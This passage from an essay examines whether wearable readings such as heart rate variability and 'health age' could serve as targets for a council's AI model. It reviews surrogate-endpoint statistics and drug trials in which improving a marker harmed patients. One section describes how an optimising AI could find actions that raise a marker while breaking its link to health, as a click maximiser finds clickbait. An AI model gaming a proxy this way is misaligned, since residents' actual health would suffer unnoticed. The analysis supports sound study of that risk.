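A "health age" has a clearer meaning, at least in principle. If a 60-year-old has the same risk of death as a typical 55-year-old, it makes sense to give her a health age of 55, and researchers could check that figure by following people over time and recording who dies. WHOOP (2025) bases its version on mortality research and reports that it agrees with people's own ratings of their health and is higher in people with chronic conditions. This is a sensible first check but an easy one to pass, because the score includes movement and sleep,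 and people who are already ill tend to move less and sleep badly.

Companies define "health age" differently. Apple's Health Age compares wearers with the average for their age and gender, according to TechRadar's *Apple Watch's new health upgrades are more than just fitness tracking tools*. TWiT's *Is Your "Health Age" Wearable Metric Actually Meaningful?* (2026) reports that Victoria Song, who reviews wearables for The Verge, got a rating younger than her real age from her Oura ring and an older one from her Whoop band. A council that made residents' health age the target for an AI assistant would in effect let a manufacturer choose the town's goal.

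Clinicians seem to have little trust in wearable data so far. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (Boxall, 2026), a technology journalist describes showing his wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments. They all told him such devices weren't very reliable and ran their own tests. He says the data did prompt him to make an appointment, although the tests found nothing wrong.

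### Does the body show how a person feels?

When a woman runs for a bus, her sympathetic nerves speed up her heart to supply her muscles. They do much the same when she hears a window break at night or sees her grandson score a goal. The response prepares her body for effort, whether the reason is good or bad. Her heart rate therefore shows that she is aroused, but not whether she wants the moment to continue.

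Engineers who work with wearable signals often can't tell what caused a reading. Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi (2026) observe in *Affective Agent* that a raised heart rate doesn't show whether the cause is exercise, worry about a deadline or a cup of coffee. Michael Snyder, a geneticist who develops health alerts from wearable data, said in an interview with lifespan.io that workplace stress sets off more of his system's red alerts than respiratory infections do. He expects additional types of data to separate the two, but said that there are no good biomarkers for mental health. Stress usually lowers heart rate variability (HRV), but overwhelming stress sometimes raises it, as researchers have seen in long-distance truck drivers and doctors on call.

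Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, examined 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults, to see whether each emotion produced a distinct pattern across many bodily measures. Emotions changed these measures, but the patterns did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses to the same emotion varied considerably.

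Results from daily life are similar. Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables*, reanalysed five studies in which people wore a device and reported how they felt. The devices measured HRV during sleep or on waking, when it is most reliable. The table gives correlations between RMSSD and reported feelings. The middle column compares people with each other, and the last compares each person's better and worse days (or weeks, for the college students).

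| Group | Between people | Within one person |
|---|---|---|
| 717 US office workers | No significant link with mood | Slightly lower HRV after days of better mood (−0.02) |
| 108 German adults with type 1 diabetes | Higher HRV with fewer depressive symptoms (−0.22), but no link with daily mood | No significant link with stress (−0.08) |
| 25 Dutch student interns | Higher HRV with lower happiness (−0.37) | Higher HRV after less mental exhaustion (−0.09), but no link with stress |
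| 55 US adults, most with a past brain injury | Higher HRV with less negative feeling (−0.27) | No significant link with negative feeling (−0.08) |
| 525 US college students | No significant link with stress (−0.06) | No link with stress |

The result for happiness among the interns is probably a fluke, since Hernandez and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 people to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably. They also tested many correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so some of the others may be flukes too. But the day-to-day correlations are consistently very small. The strongest in the interns' data was for alcohol, at −0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in a student's HRV. Mental exhaustion accounts for less than 1%, so a low morning reading is better evidence that the wearer drank alcohol than that she had a bad day.

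Hernandez and colleagues suggest that HRV may respond to serious distress but not to the ordinary range of moods. This fits the two groups with the clearest results, where the questionnaires asked about clinical symptoms, and meta-analyses that found lower HRV in people with anxiety or depression. It also fits *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being* (Sloan, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), which found that HRV in 967 American adults was related to negative feelings, but not significantly to positive feelings or well-being. If this is right, HRV might help the assistant find some of the residents who are in serious distress, but it would be nearly useless for making contented people happier.

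### The case for bodily signs of well-being

Hormones give a more encouraging result than HRV. *Positive affect and health-related neuroendocrine, cardiovascular, and inflammatory processes* (Steptoe, Wardle and Marmot, 2005) describes a study in which about 200 middle-aged people in London rated their happiness repeatedly over a working day. Cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, was about 32% lower in the happiest fifth than in the least happy fifth. Happier people also had a smaller rise in fibrinogen, a blood protein linked to inflammation, when the researchers put them under stress. The differences held after allowing for age, smoking, weight and social position. But these are differences between groups, and an individual's cortisol also depends on the time of day and when the person woke up.

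Agreement across countries is perhaps the best evidence that bodily measures and reported well-being have something in common. *Hypertension and happiness across nations* (Blanchflower and Oswald, 2008) compared 16 European countries and found that the happier ones had fewer people reporting high blood pressure. Averaging over thousands of people removes much of the noise in individual readings, so a town's average might be informative even if one resident's reading isn't. However, people in the study reported their own blood pressure, so a country where people tend to complain more could score badly on both measures even if their blood pressure was normal.

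*AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (Site and Lipping, 2026) surveys machine-learning models that infer mental states from signals such as heart rate and sweating. Some identify stress in the laboratory with 95% to 99% accuracy, and one detects social anxiety during an improvised speech with at least 97% accuracy. But the stress models were trained on data from only 15 people, who took a stress test, watched video clips and meditated. Telling whether someone is taking a stress test or meditating is much easier than telling whether they are having a good day or a dull one. Accuracy tends to be lower outside the laboratory, though a model that used movement and sound to assess isolation and mood in a retirement community still reached about 84%.

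Site and Lipping explain that developers train and check these models against questionnaires, so the best possible model would reproduce what people say about themselves. That could save residents from filling in a survey every day, but it doesn't give the council an objective measure that can overrule the survey. If people misreport their feelings in a consistent way, the model will reproduce that error.

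### Predicting what an activity will do

The newest systems are designed to forecast the body's response to an activity. Brown, Dean and Doshi-Velez (2026), in *Personalized and Context-Aware Transformer Models for Predicting Post-Intervention Physiological Responses*, gave seven university students a Garmin wristband for two weeks, and six continued for another two. The students logged 269 activities and events, such as walks, meditation, meals and classes. For each activity, the model uses the wearer's previous 90 minutes of data, the time of day and the type of activity to predict the wearer's heart rate, interval between beats and RMSSD for the two hours after the activity ends.

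The model expresses each prediction as a percentage change from the half hour before the activity began. If a student's RMSSD was 40 ms before she meditated and 44 ms afterwards, the change is +10%. Changes in RMSSD of less than 2.5% count as no change. Brown and colleagues found that the model predicted the direction of change best for the interval between heartbeats, mainly in the first hour. For RMSSD, it was useful only for about the first 15 minutes. It did less well on heart rate, even though heart rate is just 60,000 divided by the interval in milliseconds, probably because the wristband smooths the two signals differently.

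Brown and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and a study of seven students can't be more than that. They want later versions to recommend activities likely to produce "beneficial physiological responses" in a particular person. That requires knowing what an activity causes, which this study can't show because the students chose their own activities. A student who meditates when her classes are over might have calmed down anyway. An experiment could settle this by having the app randomly choose whether a student meditates or carries on as before.

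Even a perfect version of the recommender would optimise the change in a few heart measurements over two hours. Brown and colleagues say these are not definitive clinical outcomes, but a recommender that ranked activities by them would treat them as the goal. A brisk walk keeps the heart rate up for a while afterwards and lying on the sofa brings it down, so the recommender would often rank the sofa higher. It would also often rank a quiet afternoon alone above one spent chasing a grandson round the park. A longer window would correct the advice about walking, since regular exercise lowers resting heart rate over the following months, but it would do little to correct the low ranking of time with a grandson.

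Mun and colleagues' system adjusts a room's lighting and temperature in response to signs of stress. It also considers the user's schedule and past preferences, and it can decide to wait or do nothing. They have tested it only on simulated users. They describe a software engineer whose wristband detects rising stress while she is absorbed in her code, and they note that a reminder to breathe might only break her concentration. But the system's short-term memory records how her body responded to each change it made. If that response is the main test of success, the system will treat an afternoon of difficult work she enjoys as a problem to fix.

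## How a treatment can improve a marker and harm the patient

People with low heart rate variability tend to die earlier, but nobody has shown that raising it lengthens anyone's life. Medical statisticians have studied this difference between predicting an outcome and changing it for decades, because drug trials often rely on surrogate endpoints, which researchers measure when the outcome they care about would take too long to observe. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that it takes about six years for a fifth of patients with one type of early breast cancer to relapse or die, and about thirteen years for a fifth to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in roughly half the time of one that counts only deaths.

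The town's council can similarly find out within a month whether the assistant has lowered residents' blood pressure, but it would have to wait years to count the strokes. It needs to know when improvement in a marker is good evidence of better health.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion in 1989. A marker is a valid surrogate if, among patients with the same marker value, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ W | S, where Y is the outcome, W the treatment and S the surrogate. If blood pressure meets this criterion for a particular tablet, patients with a pressure of 140 will have strokes at the same rate whether or not they take the tablet. If those on the tablet have more strokes, it must be affecting their risk in some way that the blood pressure reading doesn't capture.

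Researchers can estimate how much of a treatment's benefit a marker accounts for by estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome with and without adjusting for the marker. If a tablet prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 people, and the estimate falls to 4 after the adjustment, the marker seems to account for 60% of the benefit. A perfect surrogate for strokes would account for all of it. Buyse and colleagues consider this criterion conceptually important, but write that it has not led to convincing claims that any marker is a good surrogate. The share explained is hard to estimate, and the methods that can estimate it rely on untestable assumptions.

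The adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The retired bus driver might get down from 155 to 140 with the tablet, while her neighbour has been at 140 for years without it. Her arteries have been under more strain than his. The trial randomised who took the tablet, but not who ended up at 140, so comparing people at that level can mislead even if the trial was run perfectly.

### Patient-level and trial-level association

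A doctor can use a marker to judge who is in danger if it has a patient-level association with the outcome, meaning that people with better markers have better outcomes. A drug developer needs to know whether there is a trial-level association, meaning that treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. Any group of patients can provide evidence of a patient-level association, but trial-level evidence requires several randomised trials, because each trial supplies only one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. Statisticians summarise the pairs with a trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for.

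Doctors often give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery, and sometimes no invasive cancer remains when the surgeon operates. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this complete response had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it helped patients in the long run (a trial-level R² of 0.03).

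Critics objected, fairly, that twelve trials are not many and that the trials compared very different treatments. The 95% confidence interval for the R² runs from 0 to 0.25, but even at 0.25, three-quarters of the variation would remain unexplained. Some critics also argued that the strong patient-level association was enough by itself to make the response a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument.

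They also describe a successful surrogate. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the time until relapse or death had a trial-level R² of 0.85 with overall survival. The correlation is high partly because the surrogate itself counts deaths. It is also a much more direct measure of how patients fare than a blood test.

The two levels can disagree partly because doctors act on markers. If a patient still has cancer at surgery, her doctor may give her more aggressive treatment afterwards. A drug with a poor response rate can then match one with a better response rate on survival, because more of its patients get the extra treatment. The same could happen in the town if a nurse phones everyone with a high reading. The neighbourhoods without the assistant will get more calls, and their residents may do just as well.

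### Three causes of the surrogate paradox

Complete response was a poor guide to benefit, but a marker can also improve under a treatment that harms patients. When this happens even though better markers go with better outcomes, it is called the surrogate paradox. In the best-known case, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths from heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three causes of the paradox that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified in 2013.

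In the simplest case, the treatment also does harm that doesn't affect the marker. Suppose a tablet prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 people by lowering their blood pressure and causes 15 by damaging their livers. Blood pressure readings would improve even though the tablet caused more deaths than it prevented. A more accurate cuff wouldn't reveal the harm, because the readings are already correct.

The paradox can also arise when something else affects both the marker and the outcome. Suppose fit residents score 5 points higher than unfit ones on a blood test, and fitness adds 10 units to their health. Suppose also that the substance being measured is mildly harmful, so each point reduces health by half a unit. Fit residents are still 7.5 units healthier, and anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that each point adds 1.5 units. A pill that raises the score by 2 points should then add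 3 units of health, but if it makes nobody fitter, it reduces health by 1 unit. Researchers can adjust for fitness if they have measured it, but they can't adjust for causes that nobody knows about. If the substance had no effect on health, the pill would be useless rather than harmful, and this may be the situation with heart rate variability.

The remaining cause is that the treatment improves the marker in people who gain nothing from the improvement and worsens it in people whose health depends on it. This is harder to spot, because the marker does affect health and the treatment works only through the marker. Suppose the assistant starts an exercise programme and judges it by the fitness score on residents' watches. Half the residents are already fit, and the programme raises their score by 3 points, which makes no difference to their health. The other half are frail, and each point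 is worth one unit of health to them. They strain themselves in the first week, spend a month resting and lose a point.

| | Fit half | Frail half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fitness score | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Health gained per point | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in health | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Health falls by 0.5 on average, even though the average score rises by 1 and a point is worth 0.5 on average. The council would expect a gain of 0.5 from multiplying those two averages. But the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is −1, because the score rises where it doesn't affect health and falls where it does, so the average change in health is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

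The council might not notice the harm by looking at individual participants. Those whose scores rose ended up no worse, and those whose scores fell ended up less healthy, so the score would seem to be a good marker. To detect the harm, the council would have to compare participants' health with that of similar residents who never joined.

### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Statisticians have proved that the paradox cannot happen under certain conditions. Some of these conditions are impossible to check, because they concern how the same person would fare both with and without treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that involve only observed data, so researchers can test them.

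Testing these conditions in a finished study is of limited use, however. Hsiao and Parast (2026) point out in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that researchers who have measured both the marker and the outcome already know whether the paradox occurred. They want to know whether it will occur in the next study, in which they will measure only the marker. Many of the conditions are also sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox, so a marker that fails one of them may still be safe.

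### The surrogate threshold effect

If researchers can't completely rule out harm from a treatment that improves a marker, they can require the improvement to reach a minimum size. The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced in 2006, is the smallest improvement in the marker that predicts the patient's outcome will meaningfully improve, or at least not worsen.

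Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a way to calculate such a threshold from past trials, assuming that the effects on marker and outcome follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past treatments improved a marker by an average of 2 points (standard deviation 1) and health by an average of 0.5 units (standard deviation 0.5), and that the correlation between the two effects was 0.8. If a new treatment improves the marker by s points, the expected change in health is 0.5 + 0.4(s − 2), with a standard deviation of 0.3. A treatment that improves the marker by 1 point then has an expected benefit of 0.1 units and a 37% chance of doing harm. At 2 points, the chance of harm is about 5%. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk should therefore require an improvement of about 2 points.

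Even with a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would consider high, a small improvement still leaves a large risk of harm. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues stress this, and add that a weak correlation can be safe enough if treatments greatly benefit both the marker and the outcome. They also let the risk vary with patients' characteristics, which could have exposed the problem with the exercise programme if someone had recorded who was frail.

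The method requires many earlier trials of the same marker and outcome. It also assumes that the new trial comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is reasonable for another drug of a familiar type but much less so for the first drug of a new type.

### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem with job training and schooling, whose effects on earnings take decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. It uses one dataset from an experiment, which contains the treatment and the short-term measures, and a second dataset, which contains the same measures and the long-term outcome but not the treatment.

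Suppose the assistant's exercise programme lowers blood pressure by 5 points and raises the fitness score by 2. The council has old records that cover people until their deaths. In those records, each point of lower blood pressure goes with 0.02 extra years of life, and each fitness point with 0.1 years. The predicted benefit is 5 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.1, or 0.3 years. The weights, 0.02 and 0.1, come from the records, so nobody has to choose them the way the makers of readiness scores do.

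The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the experiment assigned the treatment at random, or as good as at random after adjusting for characteristics such as age.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together, so no effect bypasses all of them.
- Comparability: people with the same measures and characteristics have the same long-term outcomes in the records as in the experiment.

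The council can satisfy the first assumption by assigning the treatment by coin toss. It cannot check the other two, surrogacy and comparability, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in this setting. They also derive limits on the size of the error when surrogacy or comparability fails.

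Using several measures makes surrogacy more believable. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product and bought it. A clickbait advert also gets clicks, but from people who aren't interested in the product. Measuring the time people spend on the website as well would partly reveal this difference, much as using several exams makes it harder for a school to teach to the test.

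Athey and colleagues draw their evidence from a job training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and predicted them using the other three. Using data from the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the true long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. This is a good result, but they were predicting later employment from earlier employment, earnings and welfare payments, which is easier than predicting strokes from a watch's readings. They hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have worked across several studies, which would at least give users a track record to rely on instead of an unsupported assumption.

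Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the index is unsuitable as the official endpoint of a clinical trial because it depends partly on patients' characteristics before treatment. The treatment can't have changed these characteristics, and someone could use them to manipulate the result. They propose learning a score only from measurements taken after treatment. They also identify cases that remain difficult for any such score, including treatments that affect the outcome directly and treatments that work through something nobody measured.

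### Resilience measures

Comparability fails if the link between marker and outcome changes from one study to the next. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, calculate how much that link would have to change before a treatment that improves the marker harms patients. They start with an earlier study that measured both marker and outcome, and draw a curve for each treatment group showing the average outcome at each level of the marker. Then they generate hundreds of altered curves that differ somewhat from the originals. They apply each pair of altered curves to the marker values in the new study to get a possible treatment effect on the outcome. The "resilience probability" is the share of these effects that are harmful, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

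They tried this on two HIV trials, using the change in a patient's count of CD4 immune cells as the surrogate for the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Of 500 pairs of curves, 7 implied harm, giving a resilience probability of 0.014. They also report a resilience bound of about 0.41, which 90% of the simulated effects exceeded.

Those figures depend on how much the researchers let the curves vary. With only one earlier study, the data can't determine this, so Hsiao and colleagues chose the settings themselves and also identified which settings would keep the bound above zero. This range of settings, called the resilience set, is arguably their most useful measure, because a doctor who thinks the new patients are very unlike the old ones can check whether the conclusion still holds. For cases with several past trials, Hsiao and Parast later removed much of the guesswork by estimating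 from those trials how much the curves vary. This works only if the new study differs from the old ones in roughly the way that they differed from each other.

### The distributionally robust method

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an uncertainty that remains even in a perfect trial. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so a trial shows how each group did but not how each patient would have done in the other group. Many pairings of treated and untreated results fit the data. The patients whose markers improved are the ones who benefited in some of these pairings and the ones who were harmed in others.

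Liu and colleagues look for a rescaling of the marker that makes a patient's change in the rescaled marker predict her change in health. They score each rescaling by how much it reduces the squared error of the prediction, compared with ignoring the marker. They then choose the rescaling that scores best under the worst pairing their model allows, instead of assuming a convenient one. When they can't rule out from the data that the marker is misleading, the rescaling shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the marker. The method can therefore discard markers that would have been useful.

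The method protects against misleading predictions about individuals, but it can still mispredict the average, as the exercise programme shows. Suppose all residents start with the same score and the same health, and nothing changes for those who don't join, so the pairing is certain. If the method can only multiply the score by a constant, the best constant is 0.1. This reduces the squared error by a tenth, but it predicts an average gain of 0.1 units when the truth is a loss of 0.5. A more flexible rescaling, which ignores gains in the score and counts losses in full, gets the average exactly right. So the choice of permitted rescalings matters as well as the worst-case calculation.

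Liu and colleagues can also transfer results to a new population with a different mix of, say, ages, by assuming that people with the same measured characteristics would respond in the same way in both populations. Their example uses the change in kidney filtration after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Kidney filtration is a biomarker, like the amount of HIV in the blood, so both demonstrations link one biomarker to another rather than to how a patient feels, functions or survives.

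### When an optimiser looks for new treatments

All these methods rely on data from past treatments. Buyse and colleagues warn that even a well-validated surrogate may fail for a drug that works in a new way, because the drug may have different effects that don't act through the marker. A surrogate can also become less reliable when other parts of patients' care change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of treatments available to patients whose cancer had already worsened.

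Drug companies develop new treatments slowly, and usually have some biological reason to expect each one to help. An AI system that maximises a marker can consider thousands of possible actions and has no reason to stick to familiar ones. In the advertising example, a system that searches for whatever gets the most clicks will probably find clickbait without a person having to think of it first.

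The threshold method could even make unfamiliar actions look safer. In the invented example, most past treatments improved the marker by 0 to 4 points. If the assistant finds an action that improves it by 10, the formula predicts a health gain of 3.7 units and almost no chance of harm. This prediction comes from extending a straight line far beyond the range of the past trials. An improvement so much larger than any before is reason to suspect that the action works differently from past treatments, or that it affects the measurement but not the body.

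Resilience measures have a related weakness. Hsiao and colleagues let their curves vary at random, whereas an optimiser favours the actions that raise the marker most, including any that do so by breaking the marker's link with health. A 1.4% chance of harm is reassuring for one drug, but if an assistant tried 1,000 actions that each carried that chance, we would expect about 14 to be harmful. If it recorded only the marker, it couldn't tell which ones.

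The council could limit the assistant to actions that researchers have already tested against real outcomes, such as treatment with established blood pressure tablets. The evidence for the marker would then apply, at least while the residents and their medical care stayed similar to those in the trials. If the assistant devised something new, the council would have to run a trial and count the strokes, which would take the long wait that the marker was meant to avoid.

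## What trials found when drugs were aimed at markers

Medical researchers have often done the long-term count of outcomes that the council would like to avoid. They gave a treatment that improved a marker to half of a large group of patients, then recorded who in each half died, had a stroke or broke a bone. In several of these trials, the treated patients had better marker readings but did worse than the other half.

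### Four treatments that improved the marker

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats. By the 1980s doctors knew that patients with many extra beats had a high risk of sudden death, and that certain drugs could suppress the beats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for these drugs. Many doctors thought it would be unethical to withhold them from anyone in a trial.

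The doubters ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) anyway. After checking that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

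The drugs suppressed the beats used as the marker in everyone who entered the trial, so a failure to suppress them cannot explain the deaths. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor seeing these patients would have had little warning of the deaths. The most likely explanation is that the drugs could trigger a fatal heart rhythm when part of the heart was short of blood.

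Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took a standard cholesterol drug and a random half also took torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

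The researchers testing torcetrapib had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but they stopped after about 18 months. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a heart attack, stroke or other major event, compared with 5.0% of the other patients, and 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points, but this did not seem to explain the deaths, because patients whose pressure rose more had died less often than the others. Barter and colleagues could not tell whether the deaths were due to a side effect or to the drug's action on cholesterol.

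Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Patients with higher levels have more heart attacks. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) tested whether bringing the level down to normal would help. Their ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to a target below 6.0%, which is normal, or to a target between 7.0% and 7.9%. Within a year, the typical patient was at 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

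In the intensive group, 352 patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, against 371 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 257 patients in the intensive group died of any cause, against 203 in the standard group, and the researchers ended the intensive treatment after three and a half years. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the difference in total deaths later faded, though the risk of cardiovascular death was still 20% higher in the intensive group. ACCORD compared whole treatment plans, so it can't show whether low blood sugar or the extra drugs caused the extra deaths. Dangerously low blood sugar and large weight gains were both more common in the intensive group.

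Women with osteoporosis have thin bones that break easily, and fluoride makes bones denser. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, describe a much smaller trial, in which 202 women took calcium plus either sodium fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. The women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24, which is almost certainly not due to chance. The new bone was dense but weak. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the available trials and found no reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses.

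### Treatments that improved the outcome too

Some of the most useful drugs in medicine work on a marker, and the trials supporting them are just as large as the trials above. The trials above therefore don't show that treating a marker is usually a mistake.

| Trial | Patients | Effect on the marker | Treated group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHEP (1991): blood pressure tablets | 4,736 people aged 60 or over | Systolic pressure about 12 points lower than on placebo | 103 strokes | 159 strokes |
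| 4S (1994): simvastatin, a statin | 4,444 people with heart disease | LDL cholesterol down 35% | 182 deaths | 256 deaths |
| ACTG 320 (1997): a third HIV drug added to two others | 1,156 people with HIV | Far more patients with very little virus in the blood | 6% developed AIDS or died | 11% developed AIDS or died |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015): empagliflozin, a diabetes drug | 7,020 people with diabetes and heart disease | HbA1c about half a point lower at first, less later | 3.7% died of cardiovascular disease | 5.9% died of cardiovascular disease |

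Aiming for lower blood pressure has also helped. In the SPRINT trial (2015), doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in half of the 9,361 patients and below 140 in the rest. There were 155 deaths in the lower-target group and 210 in the other. SPRINT excluded people with diabetes. A separate part of ACCORD tested the same low target in patients with diabetes, and it did not significantly reduce the combined number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The retired bus driver, at 155 over 95, would very probably benefit from tablets, but how far to lower her pressure depends on her other conditions.

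The clearest success is viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. The virus causes the disease, and a treatment that keeps it out of the blood stops it from destroying immune cells. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes falling viral load as a reliable predictor of slower progression to AIDS. The count of CD4 immune cells, an older HIV marker, had a worse record. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either at once or only when they became ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

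Empagliflozin helped patients, but its success is doubtful evidence for using HbA1c as a target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2014 because it lowered blood sugar. It then cut cardiovascular deaths by more than a third while lowering HbA1c only modestly. Intensive treatment in the ACCORD trial lowered HbA1c by about twice as much but led to more deaths, so ranking the two treatments by HbA1c would have favored the wrong one. Empagliflozin's benefit also appeared within months, too soon for better blood sugar to have done much for the arteries. Most researchers now think the drug helps mainly through its effects on the heart and kidneys.

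Researchers discovered that empagliflozin saved lives only because the FDA had stopped relying on blood sugar alone to judge diabetes drugs. In 2008, after a scare about heart attacks with another diabetes drug, the agency began asking companies to test whether new ones were safe for the heart. The trial that found empagliflozin's benefit was designed mainly to rule out harm.

### Could anyone have known?

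A convincing biological explanation doesn't distinguish the drugs that succeeded from those that failed. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats was so convincing that doctors hesitated to test it. The case for lowering cholesterol looked weaker in the 1970s than it does now, because in a large trial an older drug, clofibrate, lowered cholesterol but more men died.

Agreement between different kinds of treatment is a better guide. Blood pressure tablets reduce strokes whether they act on the kidneys, the blood vessels or the heart. Statins and newer drugs lower LDL in different ways, and all reduce heart attacks. People who inherit low LDL also have fewer heart attacks. If the benefit came from a side effect of one drug, the others would be unlikely to share it. By contrast, Ayupova and colleagues note that raising HDL artificially has not consistently reduced heart disease, and people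 who inherit gene variants that raise only HDL seem to get no protection.

Torcetrapib would not have passed even this test. The drug lowered LDL, probably the best-supported marker in cardiology, by a quarter, but more patients died on it than in the control group. The evidence for LDL applies to drugs that lower it without causing harm that outweighs the benefit.

There were some warning signs in three of the four failures. Earlier, smaller trials had shown that torcetrapib raised blood pressure. In the fluoride trial, bone density rose in the spine but fell by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, which is mostly hard outer bone. Before ACCORD began, according to a commentary in The Hospitalist, doctors knew of concerns that glucose-lowering drugs or low blood sugar might cause heart trouble and perhaps deaths. Still, most experts expected the intensive treatment to do a little good or at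 worst nothing. Such warnings are much easier to pick out afterwards, because most successful drugs also have side effects that could have been early signs of serious harm.

People could have known the risk beforehand, but not how the trials would turn out. Confidence in blood pressure and LDL as markers came from outcome trials, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a marker will make such trials unnecessary. Nobody has put heart rate variability through comparable trials, so the evidence for it is roughly where the evidence for extra heartbeats was before CAST.

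### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in plaques in the brain. Several drug companies have developed antibodies that clear the plaques, and brain scans can show whether the plaques have cleared. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether clearing them helps patients.

In 2021 the FDA approved the antibody aducanumab because it reduced amyloid on scans, although it had failed in one of its two main trials. Ten of the agency's eleven independent advisers had voted against approval, and three resigned in protest. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that the manufacturer, Biogen, cited poor sales when it announced in January 2024 that it would withdraw the drug.

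The later antibodies have better evidence. Lecanemab also received its first approval based on amyloid scans, in January 2023, and received full approval that July after a trial with 1,795 participants. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. Alzforum's *And Then There Were Three* reports that another antibody, donanemab, slowed decline by about a third, and that the investigators attributed two deaths to swelling or bleeding in the brain.

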